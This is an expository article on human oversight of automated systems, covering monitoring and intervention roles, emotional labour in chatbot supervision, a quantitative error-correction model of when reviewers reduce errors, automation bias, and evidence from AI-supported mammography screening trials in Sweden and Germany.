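# Human oversight roles in automated systems and the kinds of work they involve

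## What people do when they oversee an automated system

Human oversight is assigned work in which a person monitors an automated system and can step in to change what it does or what follows from it. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram that software has already scored for cancer risk. A warehouse packer judges whether goods will fit in the box an algorithm has prescribed. A customer service worker watches a chatbot talk to a customer, ready to take over. Their job titles probably don't mention oversight, and for most such workers it is only one part of the job.

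The radiologist's arrangement comes from a large Swedish trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the half of the trial that used AI, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's images, and the software also helped them find suspicious areas. The chatbot comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studied a system built on a large language model at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. The system answered standardised queries by itself. Alibaba assigned each of those chats to a human worker, who remained responsible for making sure the customer's problem was resolved while also answering other customers directly.

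Whether the packer counts as an overseer depends on how strictly one reads the word "assigned". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and adds that an organisation has to give someone the role and train them for it. Under that definition, a packer who quietly swaps boxes against the employer's wishes would not be an overseer, but one whose employer expects them to catch and correct bad instructions would be, even if nobody in the warehouse uses the term.

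### Monitoring and intervention

Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means observing what the system does and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal rule or a professional norm. Intervention means acting on a risk found through monitoring, and ranges from correcting one output to shutting the system down or sending it back for retraining. Gaube and colleagues include two steps between monitoring and intervention, in which the overseer judges how serious the risk is and decides what to do, if anything. In their hospital example, a radiologist notices a false positive, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override the software and changes the report.

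Monitoring is harder than it sounds. Gaube and colleagues treat it as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong among many irrelevant ones and acts once the evidence seems strong enough. The interface may hide a cue or show it too late. The overseer may also miss a cue that is on the screen, such as a customer's growing irritation, while typing to somebody else, or may notice a cue and misread it.

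To intervene, an overseer needs the authority to act and the skill to act well. The action must be possible in the time available and without unacceptable downsides. Gaube and colleagues also list willingness. An overseer may see a problem and be able to intervene, but not do so because intervening is slow or unpleasant or seems pointless.

Software can do some of the monitoring. Alibaba judged that its workers could not watch every chat closely, so it used software to track the chatbot's conversations and flag those at risk of failing. Flagged chats were escalated, meaning that the task was transferred from the system to a person. Workers could also escalate a chat on their own judgement. In an override, by contrast, a person replaces a single output or instruction, as a packer does by choosing a bigger box, which may take only seconds. A worker who took over an escalated chat had to finish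 the conversation and deal with whatever had already happened in it.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test based on whether the process would produce an output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, and every case needs their contribution. If it would, but the person could stop the process or change the result, the person is on the loop.

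Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published an influential scale of automation in 2000. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. The scale treats this as a single step towards more machine authority, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change in kind. If the operator falls asleep, a process that needs approval stops, while one that is subject only to a veto lets everything through.

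From this they conclude, contrary to ordinary usage, that routine approval is not in itself oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without weighing any of them is a component of the process. They define an overseer as someone who occupies the on-the-loop position and is prepared and able to monitor and intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. They apply this point to European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and under that wording a perfunctory human click could be enough to exclude a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which a perfunctory click does not achieve.

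Baum and Laux, and Gaube and colleagues, treat being in the loop and overseeing as roles, and one person can hold both. In breast screening as the Swedish trial organised it, a radiologist has to read the scan, so the radiologist is in the loop of the screening process. But the software produces its score without a radiologist, so a radiologist who finds the score implausible and discounts it is correcting the software from outside, which most people would call overseeing it.

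A person who both runs a process and oversees it has less distance from it. Baum and Laux name automation bias among the dangers of combining the roles. This is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection. They suggest adding a second, more independent overseer further from the process, or building tools that show workers where their judgement differs from an outside benchmark. They do not think either measure removes the problem.

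The chatbot supervisor fits the scheme less neatly. While the chat runs well, the worker is on the loop, because the chat will finish without them. Once the software escalates the chat, the customer gets no resolution unless the worker supplies one, so the worker's position changes mid-task. Baum and Laux define the on-the-loop position as requiring a process that always produces an output by default, and a chatbot that passes its hard cases to people doesn't quite meet that definition. In practice, the worker alternates between monitoring chats and taking over the ones that need help, and somebody else's software often determines when they switch.

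### Live and after-the-fact review

Overseers also differ in when they can act. In live oversight, a person can intervene before an output takes effect. In after-the-fact review, the output has already taken effect, and the reviewer can only change what the system does next. Baum and Laux point out that a batch of decisions held overnight for a reviewer's release is still under live oversight, despite the delay. They add a further possibility, in which people set limits on a system's behaviour beforehand and revise them in light of experience.

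Large organisations can combine these arrangements. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects individual patients' reports while a clinical safety officer checks whether the software's accuracy is slowly declining across many patients.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real case of after-the-fact review for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course had to read anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and its 159 student users, and give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it to change the assistant, so the tutors' comments went into an update only once. The tutors found the work repetitive, could not tell whether their comments made any difference, and missed having a connection with the students.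 The sample was small, and faster updates might have made the effect of the comments clearer. But some of the tutors' distance from the students is inherent in after-the-fact review, because the students have already received their answers.

The same distance protects the reviewer. Unlike a worker who takes over a live chat, a tutor who learns from a log that a student was exasperated does not have to answer that student.

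### Emotional labour

Answering such a customer well is a skill that employers pay for. Sociologists call it emotional labour, a term Hochschild (1983) used in *The Managed Heart* for "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", sold for a wage. The display is meant to produce a state of mind in somebody else. Her main example was the flight attendant, who does physical labour in pushing meal carts down the aisle and mental work in preparing for an emergency landing, and must at the same time make passengers feel safe and welcome.

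Emotional labour does not have to be kind. Hochschild also studied bill collectors, whose agency wanted them to alarm debtors and told them to get angrier. The two jobs share three features that she found in all emotional labour. The worker deals with the public in person or by voice, has to produce an emotional state in another person, and has an employer who exerts some control over the worker's emotional conduct through training and supervision.

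Workers can meet such demands in two ways. In surface acting, they change only their outward display, such as their smile, tone or posture. In deep acting, they try to bring about the feeling itself so that the display follows from it. Airlines encouraged attendants to think of a passenger as a child or a guest in their home, because being patient with a guest is easier than faking patience with a stranger. Bill collectors, by contrast, thought of debtors as loafers and cheats, which kept sympathy from getting in the way.

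The 1983 wording does not easily fit typed chat, since the customer sees no face and hears no voice. Extending it to chat still seems fair, because a chat worker has to keep irritation out of the words and try to calm the person reading them. Wang and colleagues describe customer service chat as emotional labour on those grounds. The term is also commonly stretched too far, to household tasks such as keeping mental to-do lists or remembering a relative's birthday. Baker and Walsh (2022) object to this use in *What is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong*. Hochschild calls managing feelings in private life emotion work, and that term does not cover chores either.

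Emotional labour is something a job demands, while stress is one possible effect of that demand and of many others. A packer who has fallen behind a target may be under severe stress without having to display any particular feeling, and a practised receptionist may perform emotional labour all day and go home in good spirits. Dobrosovestnova, Hannibal and Reinboth (2021) note in *Service robots for affective labor* that many service workers engage in deep acting voluntarily and take pride in it. Strain becomes likelier when what workers feel differs from what the job requires them to show.

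Job evaluation is a method of scoring the demands of different jobs on common factors, so that an employer or a court can compare the jobs' value and often set their pay. One factor, emotional demands, covers the emotional strain of a job, such as dealing with angry customers, and is scored alongside physical demands such as lifting heavy boxes.

### A claim about two kinds of failure

In their Taobao paper, Wang and colleagues write that research on human intervention has concentrated on engineering settings, such as medical imaging, warehouses, autopilots and robotics, where AI failures are mainly cognitive and people correct well-defined errors. They argue that customer service is different because a failure there can also have emotional consequences. When a chatbot gives a wrong or useless answer and the customer is angry by the time a person takes over, that person has to deal with the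 anger as well as supply the right answer.

"Well-defined" here is best taken to mean that some fact determines whether the output was wrong, such as whether the goods fit the box. The person checking the output can still miss a well-defined error because that fact may not be known yet. For example, a cancer that screening missed may be discovered only months later.

The claim is a premise of the paper, not a finding. The experiment covered only customer service, and Wang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for what they say about imaging and warehouses. A missed tumour has far worse emotional consequences than a botched refund, so the contrast can hold only if it concerns what the overseer has to handle while intervening. A radiologist reads screening images without the patient in the room, whereas a chat worker who intervenes has to address the person the failure has upset.

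Read that way, the distinction applies to tasks more than to industries or job titles, and one job can contain both kinds of work. On Taobao, the same worker might take over one chat because the chatbot couldn't handle the query and the next because the customer had lost patience. The experiment found that these takeovers had very different outcomes. A radiologist who reads scans and gives patients their results would also do both kinds of work. Hochschild saw similar variation within occupations, with whether nurses perform emotional labour depending on the hospital.

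## The error-correction model of oversight

The error-correction model is the view that oversight consists of noticing a system's wrong outputs and correcting them. It is older than most of the AI systems people now apply it to. Engineers and psychologists developed many of its parts between the 1970s and the 2000s, while studying people who used computers to control undersea vehicles, aircraft and power stations.

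### Origins in supervisory control

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms, with varying amounts of help from a computer. Researchers called it supervisory control when a person directed the computer and the computer did the detailed work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explained the name by comparing the person to a manager who gives staff general instructions and gets summaries back. It described a cycle of five activities: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Its simplest example was a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the doors.

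The error-correction model includes the monitoring and intervening from this cycle but omits most of the rest. Someone who oversees an AI system bought from an outside supplier usually has little influence over its goals and may never find out whether an intervention was right.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a way to decide what to automate. They divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and designers can automate each stage to a different degree. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. They therefore judged designs mainly by their effects on the operator, such as complacency and loss of skill. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2005), in *Human-Automation Interaction*, repeated the warning and added that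 supervising automation is neither easy nor free of error.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this kind of oversight is hard. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, and then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. But skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions. After long spells of monitoring, the same person may overshoot and set the process oscillating, and then be unable to tell whether the instruments show a fault in the plant or the effects of a clumsy correction.

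Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the human has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". That seems too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. For example, someone who would choose boxes worse than the software does can still see that a box is too small for the goods. Her claim fits better where the overseer would have to redo the computer's work to check it.

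### The five steps

In this model, oversight consists of sampling, noticing, diagnosing, deciding and correcting. Suppose a benefits officer oversees software that rules on claims. The officer opens a claim (sampling) and sees that the income on file conflicts with what the claimant declared (noticing). The officer works out that the software has counted a single payment as a monthly wage (diagnosing), judges that the mistake justifies overturning the ruling (deciding) and enters the right amount (correcting).

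An error survives if any of the five steps fails. If the steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 93% of the time for an overseer to catch and correct 70% of errors.

Organisations often review only a sample of decisions because nobody has time to read them all. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts this as practical but points out two drawbacks. Reviewers usually look at the sampled decisions after they have taken effect, and cases outside the sample are not checked at all.

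### When oversight reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. Two kinds of error remain after oversight: those the overseer missed and those the overseer introduced. The error rate after oversight is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

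Oversight helps only if this is lower than *e*, which simplifies to

*e*/(1 − *e*) > *f*/*c*

If an overseer catches 70% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides only 2% of its correct outputs, the results for 1,000 cases still depend heavily on how accurate the system was before review.

| System's error rate | Errors before oversight | Caught | Missed | Introduced | Errors after oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
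| 5% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| 2.8% | 28 | 19.6 | 8.4 | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 19.8 | 22.8 |

At an error rate of 5%, the overseer removes about a third of the errors. At 1%, the same overseer more than doubles them, because 1,000 outputs contain only 10 errors to catch, while wrongly changing 2% of the 990 correct outputs adds about 20. The overseer reduces errors only when the error rate is above *f*/(*f* + *c*), or about 2.8%, where *f* is the share of correct outputs the overseer makes wrong and *c* is the share of errors the overseer corrects.

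Errors often differ in how much harm they do, but the table counts them all equally. EDPS contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a clinic that misses a breast cancer. At an error rate of 1%, the overseer removes 7 errors and introduces about 20, so oversight is still worthwhile if each removed error would have done more than about three times the harm of an introduced one.

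Oversight appears most effective when the system is poor. With an error rate of 20%, the same overseer would cut 200 errors to 76, but that is still more than the 50 errors the 5% system would make without oversight. This comparison supports the EDPS warning that organisations may skimp on testing because they expect people to catch whatever goes wrong.

Choosing which cases to review can change the result. If the overseer reads a random tenth of the outputs, the errors caught and the errors introduced both fall tenfold, and the break-even point does not change. But suppose software selects 100 of the 1,000 outputs from the 1% system, and those 100 contain 8 of the 10 errors. The error rate among the selected outputs is 8%, well above break-even, and the overseer would leave about 6 errors overall, including the 2 in the unreviewed outputs, instead of 23.

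### Sensitivity and decision threshold

An overseer can't choose *c* and *f* freely, and signal detection theory explains why. In this theory, each output gives the overseer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Errors tend to give stronger impressions than correct outputs, but the impressions overlap in strength because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd.

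Sensitivity is the overseer's ability to tell incorrect outputs from correct ones, and the decision threshold is the amount of evidence the overseer requires before acting. Better training or a clearer display may raise sensitivity, so that the overseer catches more errors without spoiling more correct outputs. Lowering the threshold also catches more errors, but it leads the overseer to spoil more correct outputs.

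Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the standard formulas to test how well people check AI-assisted work. In these formulas, sensitivity, written *d*′, is *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the overseer in the table, it is 0.52 − (−2.05), or about 2.6. If that overseer caught 90% of errors with the same sensitivity, *f* would rise to about 10%, and the 5% system would end up with nearly 100 errors per 1,000 cases instead of the original 50.

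The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally harmful, the overseer should act only on evidence that is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where *e* is the error rate. That ratio is 19 at an error rate of 5% and 99 at 1%. The overseer in the table acts at a ratio of about 7, which is too low in both cases. With the best threshold for the 1% system, the same person would catch only about 31% of errors and override about one right output in a thousand, so the 10 errors would fall to 8.

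So a sensible overseer of a reliable system will let most of its errors through, although reliability does not in itself make oversight harmful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of people who take advice from AI. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, it is best not to lean towards either accepting or rejecting advice. When the AI is more accurate, people do better if they lean towards accepting it.

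This makes overseers hard to judge from their records. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS allows that this may reflect trust in the tool but thinks it raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. It does, but those questions can't be answered from the rate of agreement alone. The overseer in the first row of the table also accepts about 95% of outputs and removes a third of the errors. Someone who overrode the same number of outputs at random would nearly double the errors.

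Accuracy can be just as uninformative. An overseer who caught 40% of the 5% system's errors and wrongly overrode 0.4% of its correct outputs would also finish with 34 errors, but 30 of them would be misses, compared with 15 in the table. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for measuring thresholds directly for this reason. It compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people test their own hypotheses, and reports that people using the second kind kept about the same threshold as people with no AI.

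### Why overseers miss rare errors

A higher threshold is a reasonable response to rare errors, but overseers also miss errors for worse reasons. Bainbridge mainly emphasized the limits of vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention while little happens. Citing Mackworth's experiments from around 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that monitoring has to be left to automatic alarms, which raises the question of who will notice when an alarm fails.

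The half-hour limit applies to watching a source on which very little happens. It probably applies less well to reviewing one case after another, since each case gives the reviewer something to do. Reviewers' attention can still lapse, and EDPS describes falling vigilance as a well-documented effect of rare errors. One countermeasure in airport security is Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Threat Image Projection may avoid this problem, since the fake item is in the luggage image and the screener soon learns that it was fake.

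Loss of skill can raise the break-even point, while lapses of attention leave it unchanged. An overseer whose mind wanders through half the cases neither catches nor introduces errors in that half, so *c* and *f* both halve. An overseer who has lost the skill to recognise errors may still override right outputs as often as before. If *c* falls from 70% to 40% while *f* stays at 2%, break-even rises to nearly 4.8%, and overseeing the system with a 5% error rate removes a net of only one error per 1,000 cases. Bainbridge suspected that the most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, because they give operators the least practice.

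Automation bias can lower *c* even when the overseer is awake, skilled and looking at the right case. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that this bias is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is rational to give such a system less attention and do something else. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

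A person can also study a case carefully and still give the machine's answer too much weight. Sterz and colleagues use the example of a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending. The score acts as an anchor and makes the judge more aware of the facts that agree with it. In experiments, wrong AI suggestions have also made radiologists less accurate.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that countermeasures can lead overseers to reject too many of a system's outputs, and that providers may have an incentive to encourage this because the law treats oversight as a way to reduce risk. An overseer who rejects too much may look safer than one who rejects too little. But suppose a warning raised the share of errors caught (*c*) from 70% to 80% and the share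 of correct outputs wrongly changed (*f*) from 2% to 5%. A system with a 5% error rate would then end up with about 58 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 50 without an overseer.

### Conditions for effective oversight

An overseer who notices an error may still be unable to do anything about it. Sterz and colleagues asked what a person needs in order to reduce risk and identified four conditions, all of which they consider necessary.

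- **Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while for somebody reviewing software's advice on university admissions it may be enough to be able to disregard the advice. A broken stop button provides only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve.
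- **Self-control** is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Somebody who is severely short of sleep may lack it, and so may somebody whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees an admissions system and overturns high rankings for applicants of colour may meet the other conditions perfectly well.

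Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. This implies that if an employer names somebody as the overseer but provides no working override, that person isn't morally responsible for failing to prevent harm. The EDPS likewise warns against using overseers as scapegoats, and says that after a missed alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

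The design of the job can help or hinder each condition. Having to explain their decisions may make overseers more attentive. But if every override requires a report, an overseer who strongly suspects an error but can't explain why may let the output stand. In a badly designed job, bored workers may override correct outputs to feel needed. Duties can also conflict, as when a manager has to prevent unfair hiring but invite only the candidates the software ranks highest.

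Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool have different requirements. Their account needs care when errors are rare, since the overseer of the 1% system in the table could have a working override, good intentions and a clear head, and still double the errors. The best reply is that this overseer lacks epistemic access. If so, overseers need to know how often the system is wrong as well as how to recognise a wrong output.

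### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

EDPS adopts these conditions. It also lists twelve assumptions organisations make about oversight that often turn out to be false, and gives an example for each.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
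| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious illness |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when AI gave them wrong suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed an algorithm's predictions of reoffending |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Advisers to England's exam regulator had no power to alter its 2020 grading algorithm |
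| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system they did not understand |
| Overseers have adequate means of overriding | Polish job centre staff lacked the time, training and guidance to reclassify job seekers |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when simple explanations accompanied wrong advice |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's cancer recommendations |
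| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in interpreting a violence risk score |
| Overseers are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television before a fatal crash in 2018 |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Australian officials faced targets that rewarded issuing many welfare debt notices |

Most of these cases describe single failures, so they show that an assumption can be wrong but not how often. The exam case is hardly an example of oversight, since the advisers could not intervene. The clinicians' case is better evidence because it comes from a controlled experiment with 220 participants. A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which EDPS cites on the importance of an organisation's culture, is also better evidence. In its field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending,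 overseers were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The Polish case shows that a formal power to override may do little to correct errors. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In the formula, a manager's ban sets *c* and *f* to zero, so the error rate after oversight equals the system's own.

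### What the model takes for granted

The formula works only if somebody can tell whether each output was right. That is simple for a misread income figure. For unfairness, Langer and colleagues point out that one first has to choose a standard, and two overseers with different standards would disagree about which overrides were mistakes. EDPS gives toxic language as another example, because whether a remark is toxic varies with the people it affects. The model still works if an organisation writes down criteria and counts errors against them, but *c* and *f* then measure agreement with those criteria.

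Even where a right answer exists, the error-correction model recognizes only one human contribution, replacing wrong outputs. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to a broader habit of treating variation in how people work as a liability, and argues that most safety measures would fail without that variation. Bainbridge had similarly noticed that companies trained control-room operators to follow instructions, then relied on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover. An operator who prevents trouble by adjusting something early may leave no error to count.

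The formula also leaves out time, so a correction counts the same whenever it comes. Researchers in process control knew that delay could be decisive. Bainbridge separated failures that leave an operator several minutes to think from those that need an automatic response within seconds. But if the operator acted in time, the process could go back to normal. Correcting a decision about a person is less likely to restore the earlier situation. EDPS mentions suspects whom police arrest because of a system's output and release after a human has looked at the case, which corrects the error but does not undo the arrest.

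The model also assumes that a failure leaves both the overseer and the person who needs help unchanged. Earlier researchers did recognise some changes in the overseer. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators who distrust a system may spend much more time checking it, whether or not the distrust is justified, and Bainbridge noted that stress leads to errors. These researchers had much less reason to consider changes in the person who needs help, because they were concerned with systems such as reactors, where a failure may make the equipment harder to control but does not create a need to apologise to it.

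When the failure has upset a customer, an overseer can supply the right answer and still lose the customer, which counts as a success under the model. A difficult case may also affect how the overseer handles the next one. EDPS describes content moderators who must judge flagged images of violence and child abuse within seconds, often without counselling, and argues that these conditions harm the moderators and weaken the moderation. For such workers, *c* and *f* depend partly on what the system has already sent them that day.

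## Reading mammograms with AI

Breast screening fits the error-correction model better than most work, because further tests or follow-up over the next two years usually show whether a woman has breast cancer. Researchers in Sweden and Germany have also produced unusually good evidence by comparing mammogram reading with and without AI in more than half a million women.

### Ordinary double reading

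European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany, the two read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and two radiologists settle difficult cases at a consensus meeting.

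In breast screening, people were correcting each other's errors long before AI was introduced. A second reader brings a small but real gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that put it at 0.44 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women. The second reading takes a lot of work, which is hard to sustain where breast radiologists are scarce, and it can add false positives, where women are recalled but turn out not to have cancer.

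Two readers also miss many cancers. The German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026). Many of the rest are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. When radiologists look back at the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of these cases.

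By 2020, several research groups had run software on old mammograms. Lång and colleagues conclude from studies including McKinney and colleagues' *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020) that software was about as accurate as breast radiologists, or better. But old mammograms can't show how a radiologist responds to the software's advice. If only the software flagged a woman, it is also unclear whether she had cancer, because nobody recalled her to check.

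### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10.

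Readers could see the score from the start, in their worklist and on the image monitor. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the researchers told readers to look at the images themselves before switching the marks on. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and readers were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

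The radiologists made every decision about the women. They could clear a woman, recall her, ask for new images or refer the case to a consensus meeting, none of which the software could do.

Showing people a machine's score before they look seems to invite automation bias, but Lång and colleagues wanted the score to have some influence on radiologists. They expected radiologists to require stronger evidence to recall a woman with a low score and weaker evidence to recall one with a high score. In signal detection terms, they meant the score to shift the decision threshold according to how rare cancer was in each group. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, readers found one cancer for every 14 women with a score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and about one for every 5,000 with a score of 7 or below.

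### What the trial found

The detection and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Gommers and colleagues reported the interval-cancer results in 2026, and the interval-cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
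|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here has its medical meaning, the share of cancers that screening caught. It therefore resembles *c* in the error formula more than *d*′. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme cleared.

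AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Lång and colleagues did not measure the hours saved, but they estimated that at 50 readings an hour, the saving among the first 80,000 women was about 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

The trial mainly tested whether cutting the second reading would let more cancers through. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20% but doesn't establish that the method reduces interval cancers, so Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is accurate only as a count.

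The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and there was no increase in the trial in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless.

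MASAI compared two whole procedures, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, the marks or the radiologists. The most demanding standard of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is synergy, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone. AI-supported reading did better than two radiologists, but the trial couldn't establish synergy because it had no group in which the software worked alone.

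### What the radiologists overruled

Radiologists still overruled many of the program's highest-risk flags. Among the first 80,000 women, the program gave its highest-risk flag to 490. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301. Recalling everyone with the flag would have increased recalls in the AI-supported group by about a third and could have detected any cancers among those 301 women.

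Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias. That rate can show whether readers accept too many alarms, but not whether they trust low scores too much and miss cancers that later appear as interval cancers. The 2026 results are reassuring about this second kind of bias too, at least for the group as a whole.

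The gain in detection grew from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to read with the software and come to trust it more as they saw the results of recalled women's tests. Chance could also explain the difference. If trust did grow, it helped in this case, but Lång and colleagues had warned that evidence of safety might lead to over-reliance.

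### When the software checks the radiologist

MASAI's readers saw the software's score before they formed a view, but in the German study PRAIM the software also checked radiologists' judgements afterwards. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. At least one of the two radiologists used AI-supported viewing software for 260,739 of them, and both used ordinary software for the rest.

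The AI viewer had two features. The first tagged scans as "normal" when the model rated them highly unsuspicious, as it did for 59% of scans in the AI group. The second, the "safety net", covered the most suspicious scans. It stayed hidden unless the radiologist judged such a scan unsuspicious. Then it displayed an alert, marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

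The model rated 3,959 scans in the AI group (1.5%) as suspicious enough for an alert. In many cases the radiologist had already noticed a problem, so the alert appeared for only 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of those alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one in eleven displayed alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, and these cancers made up 12% of those found in the AI group.

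Radiologists also overruled the software when it tagged scans "normal". They sent 8,032 of these scans to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls. Those recalls found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. By comparison, more than a third of recalls found cancer when a radiologist had changed a "normal" reading after a software alert. These figures cover only cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed and the software's confidence was high. Radiologists found 88% of all cancers detected without an alert.

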